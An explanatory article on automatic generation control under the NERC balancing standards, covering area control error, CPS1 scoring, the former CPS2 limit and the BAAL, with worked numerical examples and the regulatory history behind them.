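# Performance-based regulation of automatic generation control under the NERC balancing standards

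## What does automatic generation control do, and who answers for it?

Automatic generation control (AGC) is a central control loop that adjusts the output of power plants and batteries every few seconds so that electricity supply in one area of the grid keeps up with demand. A balancing authority runs the loop and matches supply, demand and scheduled exchanges with its neighbours inside one metered area. In North America, balancing authorities answer mainly for measured results, and no regulator approves the control algorithm in advance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards they must meet, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards.

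### Frequency and the layers of control

A power grid holds little stored energy apart from the motion of its generators. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from that stored energy and the generators slow down; a surplus speeds them up. Synchronous generators across an interconnection (a group of areas that run at one common frequency) turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, normally 60 Hz. A falling frequency means that the interconnection as a whole is short of power and a rising one that it has too much, but frequency alone can't identify which area caused the imbalance.

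North America has four interconnections: Eastern, Western, ERCOT (Texas) and Quebec. Losing a given amount of generation lowers frequency less in a larger interconnection. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), using response figures from 2018, puts the drop after a 1,000 MW loss at about 0.048 Hz in the East and 0.148 Hz in Texas.

The first response to a drop in frequency is local and needs no message from a control room. Motors slow down and draw less power, and governors, the speed controls on generating units, raise output in proportion to the drop. With a typical 5 percent setting, a 3 Hz drop would raise a unit's output by its full capacity, so a 0.06 Hz drop raises it by about 2 percent of capacity, or less if the governor has a deadband (a range of small frequency errors in which it does not act). Together with the inertia of the rotating machines, these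 responses stop the fall within seconds. They cannot bring frequency back to 60 Hz, because a governor holds its extra output only while the error lasts.

AGC is the second layer. It works from a control centre over seconds to minutes, replacing the power that the governors supplied so that frequency can return to schedule. Dispatch comes next, from about ten minutes out to hours. Operators call up reserves, buy or sell power, and move plants to new base levels so that AGC always has room to push them up or down. These time ranges are approximate. Software often recalculates the cheapest mix of plants every five minutes, well within AGC's range, and a hydroelectric plant or a battery can follow an AGC signal much faster than "minutes" suggests.

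### Area control error

AGC needs an error signal, and the obvious one is out of reach. A balancing authority can meter its power plants, but it usually cannot measure changes in its customers' total demand directly, so it cannot subtract one from the other. *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* (2021) gives this as the reason for the standard workaround. An authority can measure the power that crosses its borders on the tie-lines to its neighbours, and it can measure frequency. Area control error (ACE) combines the two into a single number in megawatts. The version that counts for compliance is Reporting ACE:

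Reporting ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B(FA − FS) − IME

NIA is actual net interchange, the sum of the flows on all the tie-lines, with exports positive and imports negative. NIS is scheduled net interchange. FA and FS are actual and scheduled frequency. B is the frequency bias setting, a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz that determines the area's share of a frequency error; the factor of 10 converts it to MW per Hz. IME corrects for known meter errors and should normally be very small or zero. Areas in the Western Interconnection add a term to correct accumulated time error, the drift of a clock driven by grid frequency. Texas and Quebec each have a single balancing authority and need to control only frequency.

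A negative ACE means that the area generates too little, a positive ACE too much. Take an area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz that exports 50 MW less than it scheduled, at a moment when frequency is 0.02 Hz low:

ACE = −50 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.02) = −50 − 20 = −70 MW

The area should be generating 70 MW more. Of that, 50 MW would return it to schedule, and 20 MW is its share of the support that all areas must provide when frequency is low.

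If frequency had been 0.02 Hz high, the same area would have had an ACE of −30 MW. It would still be short of its obligations, even though the interconnection had a surplus and more generation would push frequency even higher. NERC works through a smaller example like this and says that when, or whether, the area corrects the error depends on what it needs for its compliance scores. The main one is CPS1, which measures over a rolling twelve months whether an area's errors worsen or relieve the frequency error. So even in the textbook case, the goal is not quite to drive ACE to zero at every moment.

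The bias term stops AGC from undoing the governors' response. Suppose a plant trips in another area and frequency falls by 0.05 Hz. If the governors and motors in the first area naturally respond with 100 MW per 0.1 Hz, an extra 50 MW flows out over its tie-lines. Judged by interchange alone, the area appears to be over-generating by 50 MW, and AGC would reduce its plants' output just when the interconnection is short of power. With B = −100, the bias term also comes to 50 MW, the two cancel, and ACE stays at zero. In the area that lost the plant, a correctly set bias leaves an ACE equal to the whole loss, and that area's AGC replaces the lost generation. NERC illustrates the arithmetic with an event in Texas, where a loss of 759 MW lowered frequency by 0.118 Hz, a response of 643 MW per 0.1 Hz. A bias of exactly that size would have given an ACE of −759 MW.

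Actual bias settings are approximate because an area's natural response depends on which plants are running and what customers have switched on. Under BAL-003-1.1, the version of the rule that NERC's document describes, a fixed bias had to be at least as large as the greater of the area's natural response and its share of 0.9 percent of the interconnection's peak load. NERC cites early research by Cohn that found a bias somewhat too large does less harm than one too small.

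*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) gives a short argument that separate areas will balance the whole interconnection even if each controls only its own ACE and their controllers don't communicate. Once the system settles, every area has the same frequency error. Suppose each area has brought its ACE to zero, and add all the ACEs together. The interchange errors cancel, since one area's excess export is another's excess import, leaving the frequency error multiplied by the sum of the biases. Because this total is zero, the frequency error must be zero, and so must each area's interchange error.

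The argument depends on four conditions listed in NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016): every part of the interconnection lies in exactly one area, all scheduled exchanges sum to zero, all areas use the same scheduled frequency, and the calculation excludes metering errors. Where these hold, an outsider can judge an area from its border meters, its schedules and a frequency reading, without inspecting its control software, and the whole North American approach relies on this.

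### One cycle, and the conventional algorithm

An AGC cycle typically takes two to six seconds. The telemetry system polls the tie-line meters, the frequency meter and the plants one after another, so the readings are slightly out of step, though NERC considers them good enough for balancing. The control computer calculates ACE and filters it. According to *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017), the filter is meant to spare turbine valves and governor motors, which wear out if they follow every brief fluctuation. A control rule then converts the filtered ACE into a total correction, and the computer divides that total among the participating plants. Each plant receives its share as either a pulse to raise or lower output or a new set point in megawatts. The cycle then repeats with new readings, which include some of the effect of the last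 correction.

The usual control rule is proportional-integral control:

correction = −(Kp × ACE + Ki × accumulated ACE)

The proportional part answers the error of the moment. The integral part adds up past errors and keeps moving the plants until the error is gone. The simulation in *Impact of DER Communication Delay in AGC* (2021) applies this rule with a fresh ACE every four seconds. Theoretical work often drops the proportional part. What remains is

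τ × dη/dt = −ACE

where η is the total correction in megawatts and τ is a time constant for which *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control* (2020) reports values from 30 to 200 seconds. With τ at 100 seconds, the ACE of −70 MW from the example above raises the correction by 0.7 MW per second, or 2.8 MW in each four-second cycle. That is slow next to a governor. Standard textbooks add a term that subtracts the gap between the plants' set points and their actual output, so that corrections do not pile up on units that are still ramping.

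Many controllers have a deadband for ACE. In PowerWorld's *Available Generation Control (AGC) Modeling*, a manual page for a grid simulator, the modelled AGC does not respond while ACE is within the deadband. With a wide deadband, plants adjust their output less often, but small errors persist.

A plant's participation factor is the fraction of the correction assigned to it, and the factors add up to one. The usual formula makes each plant's share inversely proportional to the slope of its marginal cost, which is how fast the cost of one more megawatt-hour rises with the plant's output. If that slope is three times as steep at plant B as at plant A, then A takes three quarters of a 70 MW correction (52.5 MW) and B takes one quarter (17.5 MW). Both plants' marginal costs rise by the same amount, so shifting output between them would not save money. Baros, Chen and Dhople (2021), in *Examining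 the Economic Optimality of Automatic Generation Control*, worked out when this division matches a full recalculation of dispatch. In their simplest case, the two match if cost curves are quadratic, the network has no losses, and no plant or line is at its limit. On a real grid the match is approximate, and the factors change with each new dispatch.

The formula is a small part of a working system. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* lists filtering, sampling, reserve logic and set-point dispatch among the practical elements the integral model omits. Two authorities could run the same proportional-integral rule with different gains, filters and deadbands and get quite different behaviour from their plants. Learned controllers, whose rule for acting was fitted to data or found by trial and error, either tune these settings or replace the proportional-integral rule.

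### Who is responsible

The balancing authority operates AGC and is responsible for complying with the NERC balancing standards. Reliability coordinators, which are separate organisations, monitor the wider system and oversee the balancing authorities' operations.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 introduced mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system. It required FERC to certify one organisation to develop and enforce them, and FERC certified NERC in July 2006. A NERC drafting team writes each standard and posts it for comment. Stakeholders, including the companies the standard will bind, must approve it and NERC's board must adopt it before it goes to FERC, whose review is the outside check. FERC may approve a standard only if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. It must give due weight to NERC's technical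 expertise, but it can also order NERC to submit a new or modified standard.

NERC and six regional entities, such as the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, monitor and enforce the standards, and FERC can also enforce a standard on its own. In Order No. 810, FERC (2015) approved BAL-001-2, the standard that contains CPS1 and the balancing authority ACE limit (BAAL), a minute-to-minute limit that tightens as frequency moves away from schedule. As a condition of approval, NERC had to report, after two years of experience, whether the new limit had led to swings in ACE and unscheduled flows that could overload transmission lines.

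### Rules on design, management and outcome

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulation by the stage of an organisation's work where the regulator intervenes. Technology-based regulation targets the acting stage and specifies the equipment to use or the steps to follow. Management-based regulation targets the planning stage. The firm must identify its hazards, write procedures to control them and check that they work, but it chooses the procedures itself. American meat processors are regulated this way. Performance-based regulation targets the output stage and specifies a result that the firm must reach or avoid.

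For AGC, the first kind would have the regulator prescribe an algorithm or approve an authority's own algorithm before use. The second would require the authority to keep a documented process for testing, changing and supervising its controller. The third, an outcome standard, sets a measured result and leaves the means to the authority. Internal review, the examination of a controller's code, model, training or reasoning, belongs to the first kind if the regulator carries it out and to the second if the regulator requires the authority to do so.

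NERC's balancing rules have moved towards regulating outcomes. An older standard, BAL-003-0, required tie-line frequency bias, the combination of interchange and frequency in the ACE equation, as the normal control mode for AGC. NERC read this rule loosely, letting authorities add other objectives, including optimising their own compliance scores, as long as they kept the basic mode and reported CPS1 on the associated ACE. The signal that controls the plants may also differ from Reporting ACE, for instance so that an area can repay energy it owes its neighbours.

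Another old rule required authorities to operate AGC continuously unless doing so would harm the interconnection. The redline copy of NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1, for RM16-13 NOPR* removes that duty, and what remains mostly concerns the quality of the data behind Reporting ACE. NERC's petition for the same standard also changed the definition of AGC from "equipment" that adjusts generation to a "process" that helps keep Reporting ACE within the required bounds. NERC said it made this change to give each authority the flexibility to do the job in the most effective and reliable way, and the new definition does not exclude a neural network.

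Whether outcome rules suit an activity depends largely on how easily a regulator can observe the outcome. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based rules can work well where firms differ widely and their outputs are relatively hard to monitor. Balancing authorities differ widely, but their output is about as easy to monitor as any in regulation, with readings every few seconds from meters that neighbouring areas share. Artificial intelligence in general is a harder case, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for a management-based approach to it because fixed barriers are unrealistic for the technology. A learned AGC controller is an AI system whose results appear on those meters within seconds or minutes. Is it better to regulate such a controller by measured outcomes than by reviewing its internal logic, and which of its possible failures would the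 measurements reveal too late or never?

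## How does CPS1 score a year of control?

Long before CPS1, NERC judged balancing authorities by their ACE using two criteria, A1 and A2, which came into force in 1973. A1 required an area's ACE to return to zero within ten minutes of last being zero. A2 required the average ACE in each ten-minute period to stay within set limits.

According to *Frequency Control Performance Measurement and Requirements* (2010), a Berkeley Lab report, control practices before digital computing came largely from prior experience, and for a long time they dealt mostly with commercial matters and fairness between utilities. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Standard Background Document* (2012) lists three faults in A1 and A2: they had no theoretical justification, they treated large and small ACE the same regardless of direction, and they ignored frequency.

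These criteria could give the wrong result. An area that was 1 MW short for eleven minutes violated A1. An area whose ACE swung between −200 and +200 MW every few minutes could satisfy both criteria, because its ACE kept crossing zero and its ten-minute average stayed small. In the earlier example, where ACE was −30 MW, A1 would have required the area to raise its generation until ACE reached zero, even though frequency was already 0.02 Hz high.

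NERC approved a new policy in 1996 and switched to it in 1997. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had published measurements of each interconnection's frequency error in August 1996. NERC's Operating Committee had directed that frequency should not vary more than it had in the past, and the policy's CPS1 measure tied each area's ACE to that goal. The policy also kept a ten-minute limit much like A2, called CPS2, which the BAAL later replaced. Jaleeli and VanSlyck described the new measures in a 1999 journal article, *NERC's New Control Performance Standards*.

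### From one minute to twelve months

The pass mark for CPS1 is 100 percent. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, the current standard, applies it to every run of twelve consecutive calendar months, with a new evaluation each month. The calculation starts from clock-minute averages. For each minute of the clock, the authority averages its valid readings of Reporting ACE and of frequency error (ΔF, actual minus scheduled frequency) and multiplies them:

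minute factor = (ACE / −10B) × ΔF

Dividing by −10B, a positive number, turns ACE into hertz. It also adjusts for size, since an area with twice the bias can have twice the ACE for the same factor. The authority then averages the minute factors over twelve months and compares the result with the square of epsilon 1, the target bound on one-minute frequency error:

CF = (twelve-month average of the minute factors) / (epsilon 1)²

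CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100 percent

Epsilon 1 is the same for every area within an interconnection. Its square is easier to read in millihertz (mHz, thousandths of a hertz).

| Interconnection | Epsilon 1 (Hz) | Epsilon 1 squared (mHz²) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.018 | 324 |
| Western | 0.0228 | 520 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 0.030 | 900 |
| Quebec | 0.021 | 441 |

The *Performance Standards Reference Document* (2008), a NERC guide to an earlier version of the standard, explains the compliance factor (CF) as a measure of noise. A CF of 1 means the area contributed its full allowance to the interconnection's frequency error, and a CF below 1 means it contributed less. A negative CF means that, on balance, the area's errors opposed the frequency error. The CPS1 score is (2 − CF) × 100 percent, so the pass mark is 100 percent and an area that contributed nothing scores 200 percent. The score has no upper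 or lower bound.

### A harmful minute and a helpful one

Put the area from the earlier examples, with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, in the Eastern Interconnection. In one minute its ACE averages −70 MW and frequency averages 0.02 Hz low:

minute factor = (−70 / 1,000) × (−0.02) = 0.0014 Hz²

CF for the minute = 0.0014 / 0.018² = 4.32

CPS1 for the minute = (2 − 4.32) × 100 = −232 percent

The area is short of power when the whole interconnection is short, and it adds to the problem at more than four times the allowed rate. In another minute frequency averages 0.02 Hz high and the area's ACE is −30 MW:

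minute factor = (−30 / 1,000) × 0.02 = −0.0006 Hz²

CF for the minute = −0.0006 / 0.018² = −1.85

CPS1 for the minute = (2 + 1.85) × 100 = 385 percent

The area exports 50 MW less than scheduled in both minutes, and only the frequency differs. Bringing ACE to zero in the second minute would have cut the score from 385 to 200 percent. An operator, or a control algorithm tuned to the score, might therefore leave a −30 MW error alone.

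The size of the frequency error matters as much as the size of the ACE. An ACE of −70 MW counts ten times as much against the score when frequency is 0.02 Hz low as when it is 0.002 Hz low, and it doesn't count when frequency is exactly on schedule.

The *Performance Standards Reference Document* works through a one-year example for an area with B = −60 MW per 0.1 Hz in an interconnection with an epsilon 1 of 10 mHz. In the first minute, ACE is −20 MW and frequency is 0.005 Hz high, so the area is helping to correct frequency and its factor is −167 mHz². In the second minute, ACE is −10 MW and frequency is 0.005 Hz low, so the area is adding to the frequency error and its factor is 83 mHz². The factor averages 87.5 mHz² over the first hour and 91.3 mHz² over the year. Dividing 91.3 by 10² gives a CF of 0.913 and a CPS1 of 108.7 percent, which narrowly passes.

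### Why passing scores keep frequency within the target

CPS1 relies on the same cancellation that allows separately controlled areas to balance an interconnection. When the ACEs of all the areas are added up for a given minute, only the frequency terms remain:

sum of all ACEs = −10 × B_total × ΔF

B_total is the sum of the areas' biases. Now multiply both sides by ΔF and divide them by −10 × B_total. With each area's term written out, this becomes:

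ΔF² = sum over all areas of (B / B_total) × [(ACE / −10B) × ΔF]

The term in square brackets is the area's minute factor, and B / B_total is the area's share of the total bias. These shares add up to one, so the squared frequency error in each minute is a weighted average of the areas' minute factors. If the shares stay constant, the same is true of the twelve-month averages. When every area keeps its CF at or below 1, no area's average factor exceeds epsilon 1 squared, so their weighted average, the mean squared frequency error, cannot exceed it either. The square root of that mean, the root-mean-square (RMS) frequency error, therefore stays at or below epsilon 1.

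The same equation gives a score for the interconnection as a whole, which is also the bias-weighted average of its areas' scores:

interconnection score = [2 − (RMS frequency error / epsilon 1)²] × 100 percent

If the RMS frequency error in the East is 0.012 Hz, its ratio to the target is two thirds, the square of that is 0.444, and the score is about 156 percent. Some areas may score 190 percent and others 120, but their average weighted by bias must be about 156. If every area passes, frequency has met its target, but it can also meet the target when an area fails, if the others make up for it.

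Besides the common scheduled frequency and matching schedules that the cancellation already required, the proof needs several conditions that real interconnections meet only approximately:

- Biases must be constant. NERC lets an area use a variable bias that follows operating conditions. The weights then change from minute to minute, and the twelve-month averages no longer combine exactly.
- Metering must be sound. If two neighbours use the same faulty tie-line reading, the error cancels in the total, though it still shifts the score from one neighbour to the other. A wrong frequency reading does not cancel.
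- All areas must count the same minutes. Each authority drops minutes for which it lacks good data, and these gaps need not coincide.

Reporting ACE now includes the Western Interconnection's time-error correction, which the 2008 guide excluded from the ACE used for scoring. Unless the areas' correction terms cancel, they leave a remainder in the sum of the areas' ACEs.

### What an area earns credit for

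Splitting ACE into its two parts shows what an individual area can influence. Leaving out meter error and the Western correction,

minute factor = ΔF² + (interchange error / −10B) × ΔF

The term ΔF² is the same for every area in the interconnection. The other term is specific to each area, and its sign depends on whether the area's interchange error has the same sign as the frequency error. Every area therefore starts from the interconnection's score. It loses points if it tends to under-deliver when frequency is low or over-deliver when frequency is high, and gains points if it tends to do the opposite.

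CPS1 rewards an area for a positive ACE while frequency is low because the area is making up part of another area's shortfall. If NERC counted such minutes as zero, the areas' factors would add up to more than the squared frequency error, and areas would be penalized for fluctuations that never affected grid frequency.

NERC advises operators that an area will earn high scores over the long run if it keeps its generation slightly ahead of its demand, because frequency is generally low while demand is rising and high while it is falling. The 2008 guide is more cautious, calling a negative CF "generally a good thing" provided that the area keeps its ACE small and does not seriously over-control. If many areas pushed hard in the helpful direction at once, they could carry frequency past its schedule, and the same ACE would then lower their scores.

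The split also shows that CPS1 hardly measures a steady interchange error. The interchange error was −50 MW in both example minutes, but it added 0.001 Hz² to the factor in the first and subtracted 0.001 Hz² in the second, so it had no net effect. The average score for the two minutes, about 77 percent, is what the whole Eastern Interconnection would score with a frequency error of 0.02 Hz in every minute. More generally, a constant interchange error does not affect an area's score over a year in which average frequency equals scheduled frequency. The 2008 guide states that CPS1 was not designed to deal with unscheduled power flows or with inadvertent interchange, the difference between the energy an area actually exchanged and the energy it had scheduled.

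### Interconnections with a single area

In Texas and Quebec, which control only frequency, ACE is −10B × ΔF. The bias cancels and the minute factor is ΔF², so CPS1 depends only on how closely frequency follows its schedule. If the RMS frequency error in Texas were 0.015 Hz, half of epsilon 1, ERCOT would score 175 percent.

An area that is alone in its interconnection, such as ERCOT or Hydro-Québec, can never score above 200 percent, because its ACE always has the same sign as the frequency error and there is no other area whose error it could offset. It is also solely responsible for a bad year. For these areas, CPS1 directly measures the result NERC wants. In the Eastern and Western Interconnections, CPS1 also uses credits and weights to divide responsibility for that result among many areas.

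### Where epsilon 1 comes from

NERC based the targets on past performance because its Operating Committee wanted frequency to remain about as steady as it had been. The designers measured the RMS frequency error in each interconnection over averaging periods of different lengths. In the East, the RMS error for ten-minute averages was 5.7 mHz. The designers multiplied this by the square root of ten to get a one-minute target of 18.02 mHz, which they rounded to 18 mHz. NERC used the same method for the West and Texas.

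The square root of ten is the right multiplier if each minute's error is independent of the one before, because averaging ten independent errors shrinks their RMS value by that factor. Actual frequency errors tend to persist, so averaging reduces them less. The measured one-minute figure in the East was only about 10 mHz, so a target of 18 mHz left considerable slack.

NERC deliberately kept the frequency targets looser than historic performance. With epsilon 1 at 10 mHz, about half of the Eastern areas would have been out of compliance when the standard took effect. The interconnection's score is a weighted average of its areas' scores and would have been 100 percent, the pass mark, so any area above that mark would have needed another below it. Across the interconnections, NERC puts the initial targets at roughly 1.6 times historic frequency noise, which gives a typical score of around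 160 percent.

Because of this choice, CPS1 alone does not ensure that frequency stays as well controlled as it has been historically. If every Eastern area's score fell to exactly 100 percent, the RMS frequency error would rise from about 10 to 18 mHz without any area violating the standard. NERC's Resources Subcommittee monitors frequency and can adjust epsilon 1 if performance declines.

CPS1 also checks frequency error over only one length of time, one minute. NERC warns that one-minute scores do not ensure that errors over longer periods will follow the ideal pattern. If the frequency error barely changed within each ten-minute period, the ten-minute RMS value could reach almost 18 mHz, more than three times the 5.7 mHz from which the designers started, while every area passed. This can happen when many areas err in the same direction at once, for instance when large scheduled exchanges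 change on the hour.

Whether a historic level of noise is the right target is a separate question. After frequency began to deviate at ten o'clock every night, *Frequency Control Concerns in the North American Electric Power System*, a 2002 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, examined how much frequency control a grid needs. It names four ways off-schedule frequency can do harm: it can damage equipment, degrade the supply to customers, trigger protective systems that bring down the grid, and overload transmission lines as generators try to restore frequency. NERC did not calculate epsilon 1 from any of these harms, so a score of 100 percent means that an area stayed within its share of a historically based allowance, and gives little indication of how close the grid came to damage.

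### Which minutes count

A minute counts toward CPS1 only if at least half of its ACE samples and half of its frequency samples are valid. The 2008 guide also requires ACE and frequency to be sampled in simultaneous pairs, though the valid pairs need not be consecutive. An area that samples every four seconds collects fifteen pairs a minute, so at least eight must be valid. The guide requires authorities to discard false readings, such as telemetry spikes, but to keep every valid reading taken during a disturbance, so an area cannot exclude a minute just because a power plant tripped.

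Excluded minutes do not count toward the score. In the guide's year-long example, 515,030 of 525,600 minutes are valid, so a little over a week is excluded. If telemetry tends to fail when control is poor, the published score will be too high. The standard that contains CPS1 does not limit the number of excluded minutes, and the duty to keep the data available comes from separate rules on data quality.

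The authority combines the valid minutes into hourly, monthly and twelve-month averages, weighting each by the number of valid minutes it contains. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as a plain average over all the valid minutes in the year. The guide makes one exception, for a year in which NERC changes epsilon 1, when each month keeps the target that applied at the time.

Authorities can also pool their scores in a regulation reserve sharing group. While the group is active, it is responsible for a joint CPS1 score, but each member must still meet the BAAL on its own. An authority may instead hand over its whole balancing task to another, which is called overlap regulation. The authority that takes on the task combines both areas' ACEs and biases into one calculation, and NERC does not score the other authority separately.

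Because CPS1 averages over a year, a short period of poor control has little effect on the score. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (2005), an earlier version of the standard, required authorities to retain all 525,600 one-minute values of ACE for the twelve-month calculation. An hour in which every minute was as bad as the −232 percent example would lower a typical annual score of 160 percent by less than 0.05 percentage points. NERC relies on the BAAL to catch errors of that length.

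## What limit applies from minute to minute?

The balancing authority ACE limit (BAAL) limits an area's error in the harmful direction during every minute when frequency is off schedule. An area may not exceed this limit for more than 30 clock-minutes in a row. In July 2016, BAAL replaced CPS2, a fixed limit in megawatts that sometimes made areas move their power plants in the wrong direction.

### The fixed limit before it

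CPS2 divided each hour into six ten-minute periods. An authority averaged its ACE over each period, and in at least 90 percent of a calendar month's periods the average had to stay within plus or minus L10. NERC defined that limit as

L10 = 1.65 × epsilon 10 × √[(−10B) × (−10B_total)]

Epsilon 10, the counterpart of epsilon 1, is the target RMS value for ten-minute frequency error. B_total is again the sum of the areas' biases.

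The square root in the formula makes sense if the areas' errors are independent and so partly cancel. If each area's ten-minute ACE has an RMS value of epsilon 10 times that square root, the squares of these values add up to (epsilon 10 × 10B_total)². A total ACE with an RMS value of epsilon 10 × 10B_total corresponds to an RMS frequency error of epsilon 10. The factor of 1.65 matches the 90 percent pass mark because a normally distributed error stays within 1.65 times its RMS value 90 percent of the time.

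A Western area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz had an L10 of about 54 MW, scaled from the limits listed in the Western Electricity Coordinating Council's *NERC Reliability-Based Control Field Trial Draft Report For the Western Interconnection* (2015). If its ACE averaged +70 MW for ten minutes while frequency was 0.02 Hz low, the area would be sending extra power to an interconnection that was short of it, and its CPS1 for those minutes would be about 469 percent. The period still counted as a CPS2 violation. To avoid that, the area had to cut its output by 16 MW, which put wear on its plants and made the shortage worse. NERC gave this as a main reason for dropping CPS2, along with the 10 percent allowance, which left ACE without any limit for up to 72 hours a month.

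NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) points out that in those hours it made no difference whether an area was 1 MW or 1,000 MW over the limit. As under A2, swings in opposite directions could cancel out within a ten-minute average. Apart from its role in frequency control, CPS2 was meant to prevent excessive flows on transmission lines when ACE was large. Texas had a waiver from CPS2 starting in 2002.

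### A limit that moves with frequency

The BAAL is built on two frequency trigger limits (FTL), which lie three times epsilon 1 above and below scheduled frequency. In the East that distance is 0.054 Hz, so the trigger limits are 59.946 and 60.054 Hz when the schedule is 60 Hz. For low frequency, NERC gives the formula

BAAL low = [−10B × (FTL low − FS)] × (FTL low − FS) / (FA − FS)

and for high frequency the same formula with the high trigger limit. Since the trigger limit is always 3 × epsilon 1 away from schedule, both versions reduce to

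BAAL = −10B × 9 × (epsilon 1)² / ΔF

For an Eastern area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, −10B is 1,000 and 9 × 0.018² is 0.002916, so the limit in megawatts is 2.916 divided by the frequency error.

| Frequency (Hz) | Frequency error (Hz) | BAAL (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 59.930 | −0.070 | −42 |
| 59.946 | −0.054 | −54 |
| 59.980 | −0.020 | −146 |
| 59.999 | −0.001 | −2,916 |
| 60.000 | 0 | none |
| 60.020 | +0.020 | +146 |
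| 60.054 | +0.054 | +54 |

Under the standard, no limit applies at exactly scheduled frequency, where the formula would divide by zero. When frequency is just off schedule, the limit is so loose that it hardly matters. If the area's bias is 0.9 percent of its peak load, its peak load is about 11,000 MW, and at 59.999 Hz the area could fall short by a quarter of that load and still be within the limit.

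Only one of the two limits applies at a time. When frequency is low, the limit restricts only shortfalls, so an area may over-deliver by any amount. The area that was 70 MW short at 59.98 Hz had a CPS1 of −232 percent for that minute, but it was using less than half of its 146 MW allowance. If frequency fell below about 59.958 Hz, the same ACE of −70 MW would exceed the limit.

NERC's 2021 document includes a worked table for an area with ten times this bias. The table's high-frequency values follow the formula, but every low-frequency value is a third too small in magnitude. At 59.946 Hz, for example, the table lists −360 MW, but the formula gives −540 MW.

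The BAAL is tied to CPS1 because its frequency trigger limits are set three times epsilon 1 from scheduled frequency. An area exactly at its BAAL has a minute factor of 9 × (epsilon 1)², so its CF for the minute is 9 and its CPS1 is −700 percent. Any minute with a lower score is beyond the BAAL. The squared frequency error is a weighted average of the areas' minute factors, so it cannot exceed 9 × (epsilon 1)² while every area is within its limit. If frequency goes outside the trigger limits, therefore, at least one area must be beyond its BAAL, as long as the metering is sound. In its petition for the new standard, NERC (2014) described an area beyond its BAAL as contributing more than its share of the risk that frequency will pass a trigger limit.

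In an interconnection with a single area, the BAAL is simply a limit on frequency. ACE there is −10B × ΔF, and it exceeds the BAAL when frequency deviates from schedule by more than three times epsilon 1. That threshold is 0.09 Hz in Texas and 0.063 Hz in Quebec.

An area that spends much of the year at the edge of its BAAL will fail CPS1. Each minute at the edge scores −700 percent, so an area that scores 160 percent the rest of the time can spend only about 7 percent of its minutes there before its annual score drops below 100 percent. Like the BAAL, CPS1 doesn't limit a large ACE when frequency is on schedule, because the minute factor is then zero. Western areas therefore capped the BAAL at two or four times L10 for most of the field trial that preceded the standard, to protect their transmission lines. Two federal agencies, the Bonneville Power Administration and the Western Area Power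 Administration, asked for similar caps in the rule for the West. FERC declined, leaving NERC to propose a change if later data on unscheduled flows showed a need for one.

### Thirty minutes in a row

A violation starts with the thirty-first consecutive minute beyond the BAAL. A single minute back within the limit resets the count to zero. So does a minute in which fewer than half the frequency readings are valid, whereas CPS1 leaves such a minute out. The standard grades violations by their length, from "lower" for up to 45 minutes to "severe" for more than 75, regardless of how many megawatts the area is over the limit. In comments NERC (2013) collected on a draft, one respondent asked whether an area could exceed its BAAL for 27 minutes of every hour, which the 30-minute rule alone does not forbid.

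The grace period also weakens the guarantee about frequency. NERC said in its petition that the requirement would keep frequency within predefined limits "under all conditions". Mathematically, this holds only in minutes when every area is inside its BAAL. Since each area may be outside for half an hour, frequency can pass a trigger limit without any area violating the requirement.

NERC's drafting team borrowed the 30-minute figure from transmission, and FERC relied on the team's reasoning in Order No. 810. Transmission operators have 30 minutes to assess their options and act when flow on the grid exceeds an interconnection reliability operating limit, the kind whose violation could set off cascading outages. The team thought the same period would give balancing operators enough time. It also called 30 minutes the more conservative choice, well within its criteria for the risk of losing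 another large plant, and reported that all the real-time operators in the trial supported it.

The wind operator NaturEner, whose balancing authority took part in the Western trial, asked FERC for a time limit of 60 minutes, arguing that 30 was too short to resolve an imbalance through the market. When the wind drops, an area with few flexible plants has to buy power from someone else, and if it can't arrange the purchase in time, it can only get back inside the limit by using reserves it already holds. NaturEner also asked for an annual review of the time limit, and for areas to be allowed to use contingency reserves, the capacity held for sudden losses such as a plant trip, after a severe loss of wind. FERC rejected the longer time limit and the reviews, and told NaturEner to raise the question of reserves in NERC's project on the disturbance standard.

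NaturEner had a real problem, since western areas that violated the BAAL during the trial blamed sudden changes in wind, among other causes. The case for 30 minutes is mostly an analogy, and the passage that FERC quoted has no figures comparing the risk at 30 minutes with the risk at 60. Still, a longer limit would have applied to every area, whatever the cause of its shortfall, and the rest of the interconnection would have had to cover that shortfall for the extra half hour.

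### Large and small areas

The change from CPS2 to the BAAL was harder on small areas. The CPS2 limit, L10, grows with the square root of an area's bias, while the BAAL grows in direct proportion to it. An area with a hundredth of its neighbour's bias had a tenth of the neighbour's L10, but has only a hundredth of the neighbour's BAAL.

In the West, biases ranged from 2 to 700 MW per 0.1 Hz at the time of the trial. WECC compared the two limits for four representative areas, but its printed BAAL values are about a tenth of what the standard's formula gives. WECC apparently omitted the factor of 10 that converts bias to MW per Hz. The BAAL values below are calculated from the formula, using the Western epsilon 1 of 0.0228 Hz.

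| Bias (MW per 0.1 Hz) | L10 (MW) | BAAL at 0.001 Hz error (MW) | BAAL at 0.02 Hz error (MW) | Error at which BAAL equals L10 (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −489 | 118 | 22,900 | 1,144 | 0.194 |
| −67 | 44 | 3,130 | 157 | 0.071 |
| −27 | 28 | 1,260 | 63 | 0.045 |
| −2 | 8 | 94 | 4.7 | 0.012 |

For the largest of these areas, the BAAL is looser than L10 at any frequency likely to occur. For the smallest, the BAAL is tighter than L10 whenever frequency is more than about 0.012 Hz off schedule, which happens often.

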